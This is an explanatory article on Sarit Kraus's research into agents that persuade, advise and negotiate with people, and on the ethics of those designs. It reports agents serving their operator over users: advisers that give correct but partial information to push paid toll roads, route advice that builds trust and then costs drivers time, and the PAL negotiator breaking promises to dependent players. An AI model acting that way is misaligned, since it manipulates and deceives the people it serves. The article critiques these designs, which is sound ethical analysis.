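# Sarit Kraus on the ethical design of agents that persuade and negotiate with people

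## Who Sarit Kraus is and what the public record contains

Sarit Kraus (born 1960) is an Israeli computer scientist who builds programs that negotiate with people, argue with them and advise them. This work began with Diplomat, a program she wrote for her doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, which she completed in 1989. Diplomat played Diplomacy, a strategy board game in which seven players bargain for allies and are free to betray them. On her home page, Kraus recalls that the program played three games with humans and won all of them, that it broke agreements "when needed", and that the people negotiating with it could not tell it was a computer. She then moved to automated negotiation, the study of programs that bargain with one another or with people. Logicians know her for her work on nonmonotonic reasoning, which deals with conclusions that new information can overturn.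 Her 1990 paper on the subject, written with Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor, won a Classic Paper Award from the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026.

Kraus has taught at Bar-Ilan University since 1991. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she became a full professor in 2001 and dean of the Faculty of Exact Sciences in 2023. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) named her its 2020-2021 Athena Lecturer, an award for women who have made fundamental contributions to computer science. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, or IJCAI (2023), gave her its Award for Research Excellence and credited her with "creating the field of automated negotiation". The award citations are for technical work, and none mentions ethics. Kraus has also sat on two Israeli national committees on accelerating AI, in 2020-2021 and 2025.

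### Agents, utility and the prediction of people

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal that someone has given it. Human-agent interaction is the study of agents that help, advise, persuade, negotiate with or train people. Designers usually write the agent's goal as a utility, a number that says how good each outcome is. Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares its options by expected utility: it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

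EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

In her 2017 Strachey Lecture, a public lecture at Oxford, Kraus said that people do not choose in the way that much of economics and game theory assumes. She suggested, while saying she was not sure, that this is because people are sensitive to context, know their own preferences poorly, struggle with complexity and have trouble with self-control. This is usually called bounded rationality. Kraus (2016) describes the resulting design problem in *Human-Agent Decision-making*. Game theory and logic can formally specify an agent's strategy, but people do not necessarily play by those strategies, and social and psychological factors affect what they do.

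The method in the Oxford lecture addresses that problem. It starts with data on people's choices. Companies such as Google gather some kinds of data in bulk, but it is much harder to record how drivers respond to a suggestion about saving energy. When examples are few, Kraus's group uses models of behaviour from the social sciences to decide which features of a situation to use. Machine learning then turns the data into a model that predicts how a person will respond, based on that person's choices so far. The prediction can change as the person makes more choices.

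Kraus called the prediction "just the beginning of the story". The agent also has its own goal, so the designers put the prediction model inside an optimisation problem or a game-theoretic model, which they solve to find the action the agent should take next. In some projects the environment is as hard to predict as the person, so the designers learn a model of it too.

An example with invented numbers shows the steps. An agent in an electric car advises the driver on the air conditioning, as in a project Kraus's group did with General Motors. The day is hot, and the driver has chosen 20 degrees. The agent can suggest 22, 24 or 26 degrees. A warmer setting saves more energy, but drivers are less likely to agree to it.

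| Suggestion | Energy saved if the driver accepts | Predicted chance of acceptance | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 degrees | 0.3 kWh | 80% | 0.24 kWh |
| 24 degrees | 0.6 kWh | 50% | 0.30 kWh |
| 26 degrees | 0.9 kWh | 20% | 0.18 kWh |

The agent suggests 24 degrees. An agent that had no prediction model and assumed drivers always take the largest saving would suggest 26 degrees and save 0.18 kWh on average. If this driver rejects 24 degrees twice and the model lowers the predicted chance of acceptance at that setting to 30%, the expected saving there drops to 0.18 kWh, and the agent switches to 22 degrees.

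Every figure in the table measures energy, because energy is the only thing in the goal. A designer could also count the driver's discomfort, say as a penalty equal to 0.1, 0.35 and 0.7 kWh at the three settings. The expected values then become 0.16, 0.125 and 0.04, and the agent recommends 22 degrees from the start. The same model of what people will accept can therefore serve whatever goal the designer sets. This is an inference from the method that Kraus did not draw in the lecture, and it bears on most of the ethical questions about such agents.

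In the lecture, Kraus said little about how to choose that goal. She said that the optimisation for an agent that negotiates with people looks for the strategy with which "our agent will get the best result from our point of view". A 2011-2013 grant listed in her *Curriculum Vitae* suggests that her group treats the interests involved as separate quantities. The grant was for recommendations that take account of two utility functions, the user's and the operator's.

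### Helping, replacing and training people

In *Computer Agents that Interact Proficiently with People*, the published abstract of the Oxford lecture, Kraus wrote that agents can support, replace or train people in complex tasks. Her longest-running example of support was a system at Los Angeles airport that had helped security staff decide where to place random checkpoints since 2007. Kraus built it with Milind Tambe and others at the University of Southern California. Her example of replacement was a system, built with Sheba hospital in Israel, that takes the place of a speech therapist and helps people with brain damage practise speaking.

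The training example was a virtual suspect that Israeli police use to practise interviews. Bitan, Nahari and colleagues (2016), a team that included Kraus, describe how it works in *Psychologically based Virtual-Suspect for Interrogative Interview Training*. The trainers set up a scenario drawn from historical data and give the suspect a psychological state. Each thing the interviewer says changes that state, and the program selects its answer based on the state and the context of the question. Two trainees with the same case can therefore end up in very different interviews. In a later version of the paper, *Psychologically Based Virtual-Suspect for Interrogative Interview Training*, Bitan, Nahari and colleagues (2017) report experiments with 24 subjects in which the program behaved much like a human playing the suspect. This result is evidence that the program is realistic, but it doesn't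 show whether trainees go on to interview real suspects better.

The virtual suspect led to a larger European project, LAW-TRAIN, which used mixed reality (a blend of real and simulated surroundings) to train teams of investigators in joint interrogation. NoCamels (2015), an Israeli technology news site, reported that Bar-Ilan's computer science and criminology departments would lead it. Kraus coordinated the project, which ran from 2015 to 2018 with ten partners and a budget of about €5.1 million, including about €1.2 million for Bar-Ilan. Explaining its purpose at Oxford, she said that adversaries collaborate and that "the good guys" must learn to do so too.

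These roles put different people in contact with the agent. An airport security planner can reject a checkpoint it suggests. A patient in speech therapy deals with the agent instead of a professional. In police training, the interviewer knows that the suspect is software, and the people with the most at stake are the real suspects and witnesses who will later face that interviewer. The lecture did not discuss what the designers of a training agent owe those suspects and witnesses, or which interviewing methods the agent should reward.

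### Interviews, talks and press coverage

The one long interview with Kraus in an academic journal is *Interview with Professor Sarit Kraus* (Bulling, 2014), which runs seven pages in *KI - Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German journal of artificial intelligence. The German Informatics Society's open catalogue entry lists the author, title, pages and publisher but has no abstract, so it does not show whether Kraus discussed responsible design in the interview.

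Press coverage of the Athena award adds nothing on the subject. The Jewish Press repeated ACM's account of her research on multi-agent systems, her service to the profession and her efforts to bring more women into science. It quotes only Cherri Pancake, then ACM's president, who praised Kraus for "shepherding research ideas into practical applications".

Most of the record consists of talks. Kraus's curriculum vitae lists more than sixty since 1994 and calls the list a selection, but for many of them only the title survives. The record of *Predicting human decision making*, a talk Kraus (2018) gave at a conference on human-agent interaction in Southampton, is a catalogue entry with dates. Utrecht University's *AI Colloquium with Sarit Kraus (Bar-Ilan University)* gives an abstract of a 2020 talk on formal models of how people decide. There is a recording of a TEDx talk in which Kraus (2015)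 asked whether agents could take over tasks that depend on communication.

The later material is richer. Kraus (2023), slides from a keynote in France, covers how to explain decisions that affect several people at once. IJCAI published an abstract of her talk in August 2023 and lists a recording of the talk. The abstract contains the clearest ethical statement in the record, a warning that agents may not properly understand "social and ethical values". AIhub's *What's coming up at AAAI2024* (2024) announced a further keynote, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Underline's *Smart Advice* (2024) has the video. In print, Bar-Ilan University's *President's Report 2022* (2022) quotes Kraus on human oversight, the arrangements that let a person check, correct or overrule what an agent does.

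| Date | Occasion | What survives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Interview in *KI - Künstliche Intelligenz* | Printed text | Bulling |
| 2015 | TEDx talk | Recording | Kraus |
| 2017 | Strachey Lecture, Oxford | Podcast, abstract and machine-made transcript | Kraus |
| December 2018 | Human-Agent Interaction conference, Southampton | Title and dates | Kraus |
| 2019 | Annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Washington | Entry in the curriculum vitae | Kraus |
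| 2020 | Colloquium, Utrecht University | Abstract | Utrecht University |
| 2022 | Remarks in the Bar-Ilan President's Report | Printed quotations | Bar-Ilan University |
| February 2023 | Talk on explaining decisions, University of Virginia | Recording | Kraus |
| 2023 | Keynote on explaining decisions, France | Slides | Kraus |
| 25 August 2023 | IJCAI keynote | Abstract and recording | IJCAI |
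| 23 February 2024 | AAAI keynote, Vancouver | Recording and automatic transcript | Underline |

### What the Oxford lecture leaves out

The Strachey Lecture is Kraus's fullest spoken account of the method, and it contains no explicit discussion of ethics. She describes agents that persuade, meaning that they try to change what a person believes or chooses by communicating with that person. She does not mention manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or disregards a person's own reasons. She also does not discuss consent, or disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with a machine and whose interests it serves. She comes closest in a passing remark about robots that search a building, when she says there are "decisions that people don't want the robot to make".

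This silence is weak evidence about what Kraus thinks. The lecture was a technical talk of about forty minutes to a computer science audience, and the transcript ends with her closing thanks, before any questions. The transcript is also machine-generated, so its exact wording is unreliable. It has "non-Newtonian reasoning" in place of nonmonotonic reasoning, and "athletes" as the people Israeli police learn to interview. It also gives 1992 as the year of Kraus's doctorate, while her curriculum vitae gives 1989. Only passages with a clear meaning are safe to quote.

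Because there are so few direct statements by Kraus, readers of her papers can easily attribute their own opinions to her. The car example shows the difference between what she said and what a reader might infer. Kraus said that an agent has a goal and that its designers want it to maximise expected utility or satisfy that goal. The claim that leaving the driver's comfort out of the goal changes the advice is an inference from how such systems work, and she may or may not regard it as important. The following sections label such inferences, attribute other people's arguments to them by name, and indicate where no statement by Kraus has been found.

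*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) lists Kraus among its seventeen authors. It is the first report of a Stanford project that plans to assess AI periodically for a century. Grosz and Stone (2018) write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the report predicts AI will improve daily life and also create "profound societal and ethical challenges". Kraus's authorship is reasonable evidence that she accepted the report's general outlook, but it does not show which sentences she wrote or how she would apply them to an agent built to change someone's mind.

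## Persuading people, and when persuasion becomes manipulation

In the Oxford lecture, Kraus described two persuasive agents that she would like to have. One would convince her to eat something healthy instead of cake. The other would whisper in her ear while she tried to get her son off his smartphone. Kraus would be asking for both agents, but the second would help her persuade her son, who might not know that a program was involved. She did not comment on this difference.

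Kraus does not mention manipulation in the published description of her 2015 TEDx talk. She calls communication "something that we, as humans, do best" and asks whether programs that work in one domain can generalise to others. No public statement has turned up in which Kraus says when persuasion becomes manipulation.

### How people argue

The research began when Intel asked for an agent that would whisper suggestions to people during discussions. Kraus and her student Ariel Rosenfeld planned to build it on argumentation theory, a branch of logic that represents a debate as a graph. Each node is an argument, and each link shows one argument attacking or supporting another. The graph can be used to find "extensions", which are sets of arguments that are consistent with one another and survive the attacks on them.

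Before building anything, Kraus asked Rosenfeld to check whether people argue this way. They used six fictional cases from the literature. In one, a spouse wants to buy an SUV and their partner replies that it is too expensive. When participants chose what to say next, 35% picked "let's take a loan", though every version of the theory the team tried gave this argument a very low weight. The team then looked at transcripts of real discussions about capital punishment and trial by jury, where fewer than 45% of the arguments belonged to any extension. Kraus called this "extremely discouraging".

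So Rosenfeld and Kraus learned a model from data instead. It used features from argumentation theory and psychology, plus a new one called relevance, which measures how close an argument is to those just made. They report in *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior* that the model predicted people's choice of argument with 76% accuracy.

In an experiment with 204 people, the team tried several ways of turning predictions into suggestions. Kraus expected people to welcome arguments they had not thought of, as she would herself, but they liked those least. The most successful agent suggested arguments that the person was already likely to make and that were close to the current topic. People were also more satisfied with this agent. That is a good result for an assistant whose job is to offer acceptable suggestions. But acceptance does not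 show that anyone reasoned better, and an agent that maximises it will tend to give people more of what they already think.

### An agent that changes minds

Kraus's larger aim was to build an agent that could convince people. Rosenfeld and Kraus described one in their 2016 paper *Strategical Argumentative Agent for Human Persuasion*, and Kraus explained it at Oxford.

The first component is a weighted graph of arguments. The team collected conversations between people to find out which arguments come up, then used questionnaires to estimate how strong each argument is alone and how strongly it attacks or supports others. The second component is a model that predicts what the person will say next from the sequence of arguments so far. As in the earlier study, people were not always consistent, and 33% of the students used at least two arguments that attacked each other.

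The agent does not know which arguments a particular person accepts, or how much weight they give them. It therefore keeps a probability for each graph the person might have in mind, and updates the probabilities after every reply. If *g* is a possible graph, *a* the agent's argument and *r* the reply, then in simplified form

new P(*g*) ∝ P(*r* | *g*, *a*) × old P(*g*).

In an example with invented numbers, someone has chosen cake over a healthy bar. The agent assigns equal probability to two beliefs the person might hold, that the bar has much less sugar or that the two are equally sugary. It argues that the bar has less sugar, and the person replies that those bars are full of sugar. If 20% of people with the first belief and 60% of people with the second would reply this way, the probability that this person holds the second belief rises from 50% to 75%. Another argument about sugar would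 now probably fail, so the agent may do better to mention fibre.

The last component is planning. An argument that achieves little by itself may make a later, stronger one more effective, so the agent compares whole sequences of arguments. Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a series of choices made without full knowledge of the situation, in which each choice affects what happens next. There are too many possible conversations to check them all, so the agent simulates a sample of them and concentrates on the promising branches, a technique called Monte Carlo tree search.

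Kraus's team tested the agent on whether computer science undergraduates should go on to a master's degree, and on a choice between chocolate cake and a healthy snack bar. For the snack test, people came to the laboratory and said which they wanted, the agent argued for the other, and they received a snack when they left. Kraus said the agent did as well on the master's degree question as people trying to convince their friends. It did significantly better on the snack question than a baseline agent that followed argumentation theory. She added that changing someone's mind is "extremely difficult", for people as well as for the agent.

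The snack was real, so the experiment measured a choice with a small consequence, which is better evidence than a stated opinion. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone ate differently the next day. It also doesn't show that the agent promotes healthy eating, because the agent argued for cake to everyone who had picked the bar.

### Two definitions of manipulation

The philosopher Michael Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, defines manipulation as trying to get someone to believe, feel or do something without caring whether the chosen method reveals to that person the reasons for it. Manipulation in this sense can be open, and it can be well meant. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, so that the person does not understand what is steering their choice.

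The snack agent does fairly well on the second definition. It gives arguments in plain words, and the person can think about them and reject them. The person cannot see the planning behind each argument, but that would count as hidden influence only if the plan relied on a weakness, such as a tendency to give in after a certain sequence of points. The method doesn't specifically look for weaknesses, but nothing in it prevents the agent from exploiting them, and the search would tend to find such a sequence if it worked.

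The agent is more likely to count as manipulative under Klenk's definition. Rosenfeld and Kraus took the arguments from real conversations, so many of them are probably genuine reasons. But the agent selects an argument for its expected effect, and whether the argument is a good reason matters only if it changes that effect. For example, the same program recommends the bar to one person and the cake to the next, depending only on what each first picked. A program cannot care or fail to care about anything, so the charge of manipulation has to be against the designers and the goal they set.

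In the designers' defence, they were measuring the ability to change minds, and arguing against each person's first choice is a sensible way to do that. Debating coaches and defence lawyers also argue for the side they are given, and Klenk's definition may count too many of them as manipulative. But a lawyer, unlike the snack agent, faces an opponent and works under rules against misleading the court. A designer who accepted Klenk's definition could let the agent search only among arguments that are true and relevant to what the person cares about. The agent would probably persuade fewer people. Kraus has not publicly proposed or rejected such a restriction.

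### When the agent works for someone else

The snack agent had no stake in the outcome. Between 2011 and 2014, Amos Azaria, Kraus and others studied agents that do. *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, which Azaria, Gal and colleagues expanded from a 2012 conference paper, gives the example of a navigation system that recommends routes to commuters. The driver wants a short trip, while the system is meant to save fuel. In another example, a medical system recommends an older antibiotic over a new, highly effective one to slow the spread of drug resistance. This sets one patient's interests against everyone else's, so the conflict can arise even if the system's owner isn't greedy.

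Their agent recommends the option *d* with the lowest value of

(1 − *w*) × user's cost(*d*) + *w* × agent's cost(*d*).

The team calls *w* the agent's selfishness. It ranges from 0, where the agent considers only the driver, to 1, where it considers only itself. The team simulated 10,000 drivers for each value of *w* and chose the value that gave the *agent* the lowest total cost. The agent still considers the driver's time, because a driver who gets bad advice stops listening, and the paper therefore describes the user's cost as "a means to an end".

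They tested the agent in a game with four routes. Participants earned more for shorter trips and knew that the adviser's goal differed from theirs. One version of the agent modelled drivers as favouring whatever had worked best so far. Another used a model from behavioural economics, in which people give the most weight to recent experience and do not always pick the option that looks best.

| Adviser | *w* | Fuel (litres) | Travel time (minutes) | Advice followed |
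|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.20 | 64.0 | – |
| Always the driver's best route | 0 | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
| Always the agent's best route | 1 | 5.88 | 64.3 | 31.0% |
| Weighted, simple model of drivers | 0.29 | 5.76 | 56.6 | 70.8% |
| Weighted, behavioural model | 0.58 | 5.08 | 64.8 | 52.6% |

Weighting the driver's costs does restrain the agent. Most drivers stopped following the purely selfish adviser, so it saved little fuel. With the simple model, drivers saved more than seven minutes a trip compared with having no advice, and fuel use fell. With the behavioural model, the agent could be twice as selfish. It saved the most fuel, but the drivers' whole gain disappeared. Azaria and colleagues write that the agent changes choices "such that both will benefit", which is true with the simple model (fourth row of the table) but not with the behavioural model (fifth row).

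In a second game, about a car's air conditioning, the agent's advice left users worse off. It cut energy use by 24% compared with no advice, but users' average score, which combined comfort and energy use, fell from 12.29 to 11.02. With an adviser that always recommended the lowest setting, users averaged 11.26.

One pair of rounds from the route game shows how this can happen. The agent first recommended a route that took the driver only 18 minutes but used a lot of fuel. In the next round it recommended a 31-minute route that used very little. The driver accepted both. A person who did this might be building trust in order to take advantage of it later. The agent did not plan this for the driver, since it applies the same weight in every round and keeps no record of the person. But the team chose that weight because, over many simulated drivers, good advice in some rounds makes people follow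 advice that is worse for them in others.

The authors answer that they chose a "confrontational" setting on purpose, that longer relationships would shift the weight towards the user, and that a designer who values the user's satisfaction can add it to the goal. These points are fair, but the second depends on users noticing that they are doing badly, and drivers in the game learned only how long their own route had taken. The paper mentions manipulation once, in a warning that adjusting the weights to a user's acceptance rate "may cause a user to feel manipulated". That concern is about how users feel, so an agent could address it by making its manipulation harder to detect.

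### Persuading with true statements

An agent can also steer people by choosing what to tell them. *Strategic Information Disclosure to People with Multiple Alternatives*, a 2011 conference paper by Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues, studies agents that give people "correct yet partial information" to further the designer's goal, which may differ from the user's.

In an invented example, a free road is jammed on 30 of every 100 mornings, and a driver will pay for the toll road only if the chance of a jam is at least 50%. If a traffic centre that earns money from tolls reported what it saw, she would pay on 30 mornings. Instead, it warns of a 50% chance of a jam on all 30 jammed mornings and on 30 of the 70 clear ones. That figure is correct because half of the warnings fall on jammed mornings. The driver now pays on 60 mornings, although the centre has never told her anything false.

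This has limits because the driver in the example knows how the centre decides when to warn her, and would ignore warnings that carried no information. Azaria (2012) notes that when the two sides' goals are directly opposed, the agent will most likely reveal nothing and the person will most likely ignore its advice.

The method is more powerful when people do not calculate in this way. The journal version, *Strategic Information Disclosure to People with Multiple Alternatives* (Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2013), reports a similar road game in which drivers earned money for reaching a meeting on time. Drivers avoided jammed roads even when they had plenty of time, and so paid unnecessary tolls. One agent modelled drivers as maximising their earnings, while a second learned from data how they actually chose. The second agent earned the traffic centre 0.431 points per driver, compared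 with 0.319 for the first, but drivers earned less on average, $19.00 instead of $21.20.

In another game, sellers decided how many sandwiches to make for a conference. Most of them reasoned close to the way the theory assumes, and the learned model gave the agent no significant advantage. The two games suggest that the extra profit came from the gap between what people chose and what would have paid them best. The $2.20 may overstate the harm in real life, where people dislike sitting in traffic and may happily pay to avoid it, but players in the game gave up real bonus money to avoid imaginary traffic.

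Azaria and colleagues say the drivers' loss "isn't of great concern", since a centre that cares about drivers can add their earnings to its own goal. This fix is technically easy, but their argument gives the owner of a toll road no reason to make it. They also describe their method as "human behavior manipulation", apparently as a neutral technical term.

Whether this agent manipulates people depends on which of the two definitions is used. There is at most a weak case for calling it manipulation under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, because participants knew the centre's preferences and saw the correct probabilities, so little was hidden from them. Under Klenk's definition it is clearly manipulation, because the centre picks each message for the toll it brings in. In a real navigation app, few drivers would know the owner's preferences, so the agent would probably count as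 manipulative under both definitions.

### Self-control and stubborn minds

Kraus's examples suggest a defence of persuasive agents, although she has not presented them that way. People often fail to do what they think best, and some would welcome help. Someone who asks an agent on Monday to argue against cake on Friday has set the agent's goal and can withdraw it. The agent then helps that person act on their considered judgement instead of a passing temptation.

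This is a strong defence of the cake agent, but it applies to few of the other agents. The son did not ask for help with his smartphone, though a parent has some authority to persuade a child. Participants in the snack experiment had not asked anyone to change their minds, and those who began with the healthy bar were encouraged to choose the tempting snack instead. The drivers had no self-control problem.

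The other part of the defence is that persuasion seldom works, so a persuasive agent can do little damage. Kraus qualified this in the lecture, saying that her group had started work on people without an opinion and that she expected them to be easier to convince. The route and toll agents likewise only had to influence a choice between roads that people had no strong feelings about.

Language models have weakened this part of the defence further. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates with a clear winner. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues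 with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had much less effect than filling the conversation with information.

Both studies measured opinions, which are easier to change than habits. The second is relevant to Klenk's worry because the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Rosenfeld and Kraus's agent could use only arguments that people had already made about two topics. A language model can produce new arguments, including false ones, on any topic, so rewarding persuasion alone is riskier with a language model than it was with their agent in 2016.

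### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Article 5 covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

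Very little of the work described here would come near that threshold. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and a slice of cake is not a significant harm. A commercial version of the toll agent would come closer. It would say nothing false and would cost each driver a few dollars at a time, but according to the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate, and a commuter might follow such advice every working day for years. A regulator would still have to show that partial but accurate information had appreciably impaired the driver's ability to decide. The ban is therefore much narrower than either philosophical definition, and it leaves most decisions about what a persuasive agent may do to the people who set the agent's goal.

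## Negotiating with people: self-interest, fairness and disclosure

Kraus and Michele Gelfand, a psychologist then at the University of Maryland who studies culture and negotiation, disagreed about what goal a negotiating agent should have. Kraus (2018) recalled the disagreement in a short note for Gelfand's website. It concerned an agent they had developed together, which Kraus presented in a talk in June 2010. Gelfand argued that the agent needed to be cooperative, because people break unfair agreements. Kraus thought it should maximise its expected utility. If unfairness does lead people to break agreements, she answered, "this criterion should be part of the utility function".

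The one-paragraph note gives Gelfand's view only in Kraus's words. A more direct statement by Kraus about fairness has not been found.

### When fairness pays

Gelfand's argument, as Kraus reports it, rests on the premises that people tend to break deals they consider unfair and that a broken deal is worth little to the agent. Kraus accepts both premises but replies that an agent that can predict which deals people will break already has a selfish reason to avoid them, so it needs no separate rule to cooperate.

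Suppose an agent and a person divide 100 points, and both get nothing if the person breaks the deal. The numbers are invented.

| Split (agent / person) | Chance that the person keeps the deal | Agent's expected points | Person's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 50% | 35 | 15 |
| 55 / 45 | 90% | 49.5 | 40.5 |
| 70 / 30 | 90% | 63 | 27 |

If people keep the 70/30 deal only half the time, the agent scores higher with 55/45, so it behaves as Gelfand wanted even though its only goal is its own score. But if people keep the 70/30 deal as often as the fairer one, the agent gains 13.5 points by choosing it, and the person loses the same amount. The fairer deal stops being better for the agent once people keep the 70/30 deal more than about 71% of the time (49.5 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.71).

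The agent therefore treats people well to the extent that they can harm its interests. A tenant with nowhere else to live can't walk away from a bad contract the way a supplier with other customers can, and someone who never learns that others got a better price has no reason to walk away. This is an inference from the method, and Kraus's note does not discuss such people. Gelfand's argument, at least in Kraus's version, gives the agent no reason to treat them well either, because it also depends on people breaking unfair deals.

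A designer could protect them by making the agent value fairness in its own right. Suppose the agent subtracts *k* points from its score for every point by which its share exceeds the person's. If people keep both deals 90% of the time, the agent compares 0.9 × (70 − 40*k*) with 0.9 × (55 − 10*k*), and it prefers the fairer split whenever *k* is above 0.5. The tenant then gets 45 points instead of 30, and the agent's owner gets 55 instead of 70.

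Kraus's reply could also cover this design, but her wording suggests she was thinking of broken deals. One advantage of her approach over a general instruction to be cooperative is that the designer has to write down how much fairness is worth, so other people can see the number and dispute it.

### Agents that can break their word

The agent in the 2010 talk was probably PURB. Gal, Kraus, Gelfand and colleagues tested it on 209 students in Lebanon and the United States, and published the results in 2011 as *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures*. In the game, two players trade coloured chips that they need to cross a board. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and each leftover chip earns 5. Agreements are not binding, so after each one the players decide how many of the promised chips to send. PURB gave some weight to the other player's score, and more if that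 player had been cooperative. It always kept its first promise, because psychologists had found that early breaches do lasting damage to cooperation.

In *A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation*, Haim, Gal and colleagues (2012) tested a successor called PAL on 157 people in Lebanon, the United States and Israel. PAL used machine learning to predict how people would respond and then maximised its own expected score. The two agents roughly represent the two sides of the argument, although Kraus and Gelfand co-authored both papers.

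| Agent and country | Agent's score | People's score | Promised benefit the agent delivered | Promised benefit people delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURB, Lebanon | 159 | 180 | 98% | 92% |
| PURB, United States | 170 | 146 | 62% | 65% |
| PAL, Lebanon | 132.6 | 94.9 | 39% | 69% |
| PAL, United States | 192.6 | 75.8 | 19% | 60% |
| PAL, Israel | 152.8 | 97.9 | 38% | 50% |

Haim and colleagues emphasise that PAL outscored people in all three countries, while PURB had lost to people in Lebanon. But PAL scored lower in Lebanon than PURB did, and won there because its opponents did much worse. In the United States, PAL scored higher than PURB. Different students played the two agents, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Gelfand's advice would have helped in one country but not the other.

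PAL was least reliable when it did not need the other player. In games where it started with all the chips it needed but the person needed a trade to reach the goal, PAL delivered 5% of what it had promised in the United States, 8% in Lebanon and 22% in Israel. People in this dependent position averaged 8.75 points against PAL in the United States and 15.3 in Lebanon, compared with 104 and 154 against PURB. These players were the game's equivalent of the tenant. Haim and colleagues did not program PAL to treat them this way, but found the pattern afterwards by watching it play.

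In one game in Israel, the person broke the first two agreements, which PAL had kept, and PAL then broke the next two. PAL kept the fifth. In the sixth, the person sent the chip PAL needed to reach its goal, and PAL sent none of the three chips it had promised in return. The paper presents this game as an example of PAL's "ability to establish a reciprocal relationship with its partner".

The rules allowed players to break promises, and people often did, so PAL was not cheating. Neither was Diplomat when it broke agreements in a game built on betrayal. Outside a game, though, someone can lose money or a job because of a broken promise, and PAL's goal included no term for that harm.

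### Counting other people's gains

In her 2016 survey of her group's agents, Kraus defended self-interest as a design goal. One agent, NegoChat, which negotiates the terms of a job by online chat, got better deals for itself than an earlier agent did, and in less time, but people did worse against it on average. Kraus wrote that some of its success came from leaving people with worse deals. She argued that "this should not be seen as a fault", since the goal was to maximise the agent's score. She added that future agents might instead try to maximise social welfare, the combined gain of everyone in the negotiation.

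In the note about Gelfand, Kraus says that one of her graduate students had recently developed an agent that tried to maximise both its expected utility and social welfare. She had used the discussions with Gelfand to justify it. This is evidence that Gelfand's objection influenced the group's work, though Kraus doesn't say there that she had changed her mind about self-interested agents.

Kraus does not name the student. He is probably Alon Stern, though this is an inference. Kraus's curriculum vitae lists his 2021 master's thesis, "Tuning Between Individual Utility and Social Welfare". *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (Stern, Kraus and Sarne, 2022) describes an agent called HerbT+, an early version of which won the social welfare category in a 2018 competition for negotiating programs. The paper also makes an argument very like Gelfand's, that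 a deal "excellent for one side and terrible for the other" will not last. Its example is a worker who accepts poor conditions and soon looks for a better job, which assumes that one is available.

Leaving aside a discount for delay, HerbT+ tries to maximise

*β* × average gain of all parties + (1 − *β*) × its own gain.

The user sets *β* from 0, which makes the agent wholly selfish, to 1, which makes it wholly social. The team compared HerbT+ with 15 leading agents in negotiations involving 63 programs. With few exceptions, HerbT+ came first when social welfare had a substantial weight.

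Social welfare in this sense differs from fairness because it is the average gain, however unevenly that gain is divided. In the earlier example, the 70/30 and 55/45 splits both give an average gain of 50 points. With *β* at 0.5, and people equally likely to keep either deal, the first split scores 60 for the agent and the second scores 52.5. The 70/30 split scores higher whenever *β* is below 1, and the two tie when it is 1. The formula helps when the total can grow, for example when one side gives up something it hardly values and the other side badly wants. To favour an even split, a designer could multiply the gains instead of adding them, since 55 × 45 is 2,475 and 70 × 30 is 2,100.

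Another problem could arise if an agent like HerbT+ negotiated with people. HerbT+ has no information about its opponents' preferences, so it uses the predicted probability that each will accept an offer as an estimate of that opponent's gain. Stern and colleagues found a strong correlation between acceptance probability and gain among the programs they tested. But a tenant with nowhere else to go will accept almost any lease. An agent using this estimate would rate a bad lease as very good for her, and the error would be largest for people with the fewest alternatives.

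Kraus was also an invited speaker at a 2020 workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The Cooperative AI Foundation's page for her has only placeholder text, with no record of what she said.

### An opening offer meant to be refused

At Oxford, Kraus played a video of a salary negotiation agent that matches her description of NegoChat. The agent opens with an offer covering every issue. According to the narration, its designers "don't expect the human counterpart to accept this offer" and use it as an anchor. The agent then discusses one issue at a time, starting with the one that matters most to the other side. In the video, the employer cares most about salary, so the agent makes a concession on salary and looks for changes on other issues that keep its own total about the same.

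Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their judgements towards the first number they encounter, even when it carries little information. If a candidate who would accept 15,000 shekels a month opens by asking for 20,000, the employer may settle at 17,000 instead of 16,000.

A high opening offer is also ordinary bargaining. Kraus notes in the 2016 survey that human negotiators usually start above or below the value they hope to reach, which leaves room for concessions. Employers expect this and can respond with a low figure. The candidate hasn't lied, because an offer is a proposal, not a factual claim. An opening offer that only leaves room to bargain is also hard to call manipulation, because it hardly bypasses the employer's own reasons.

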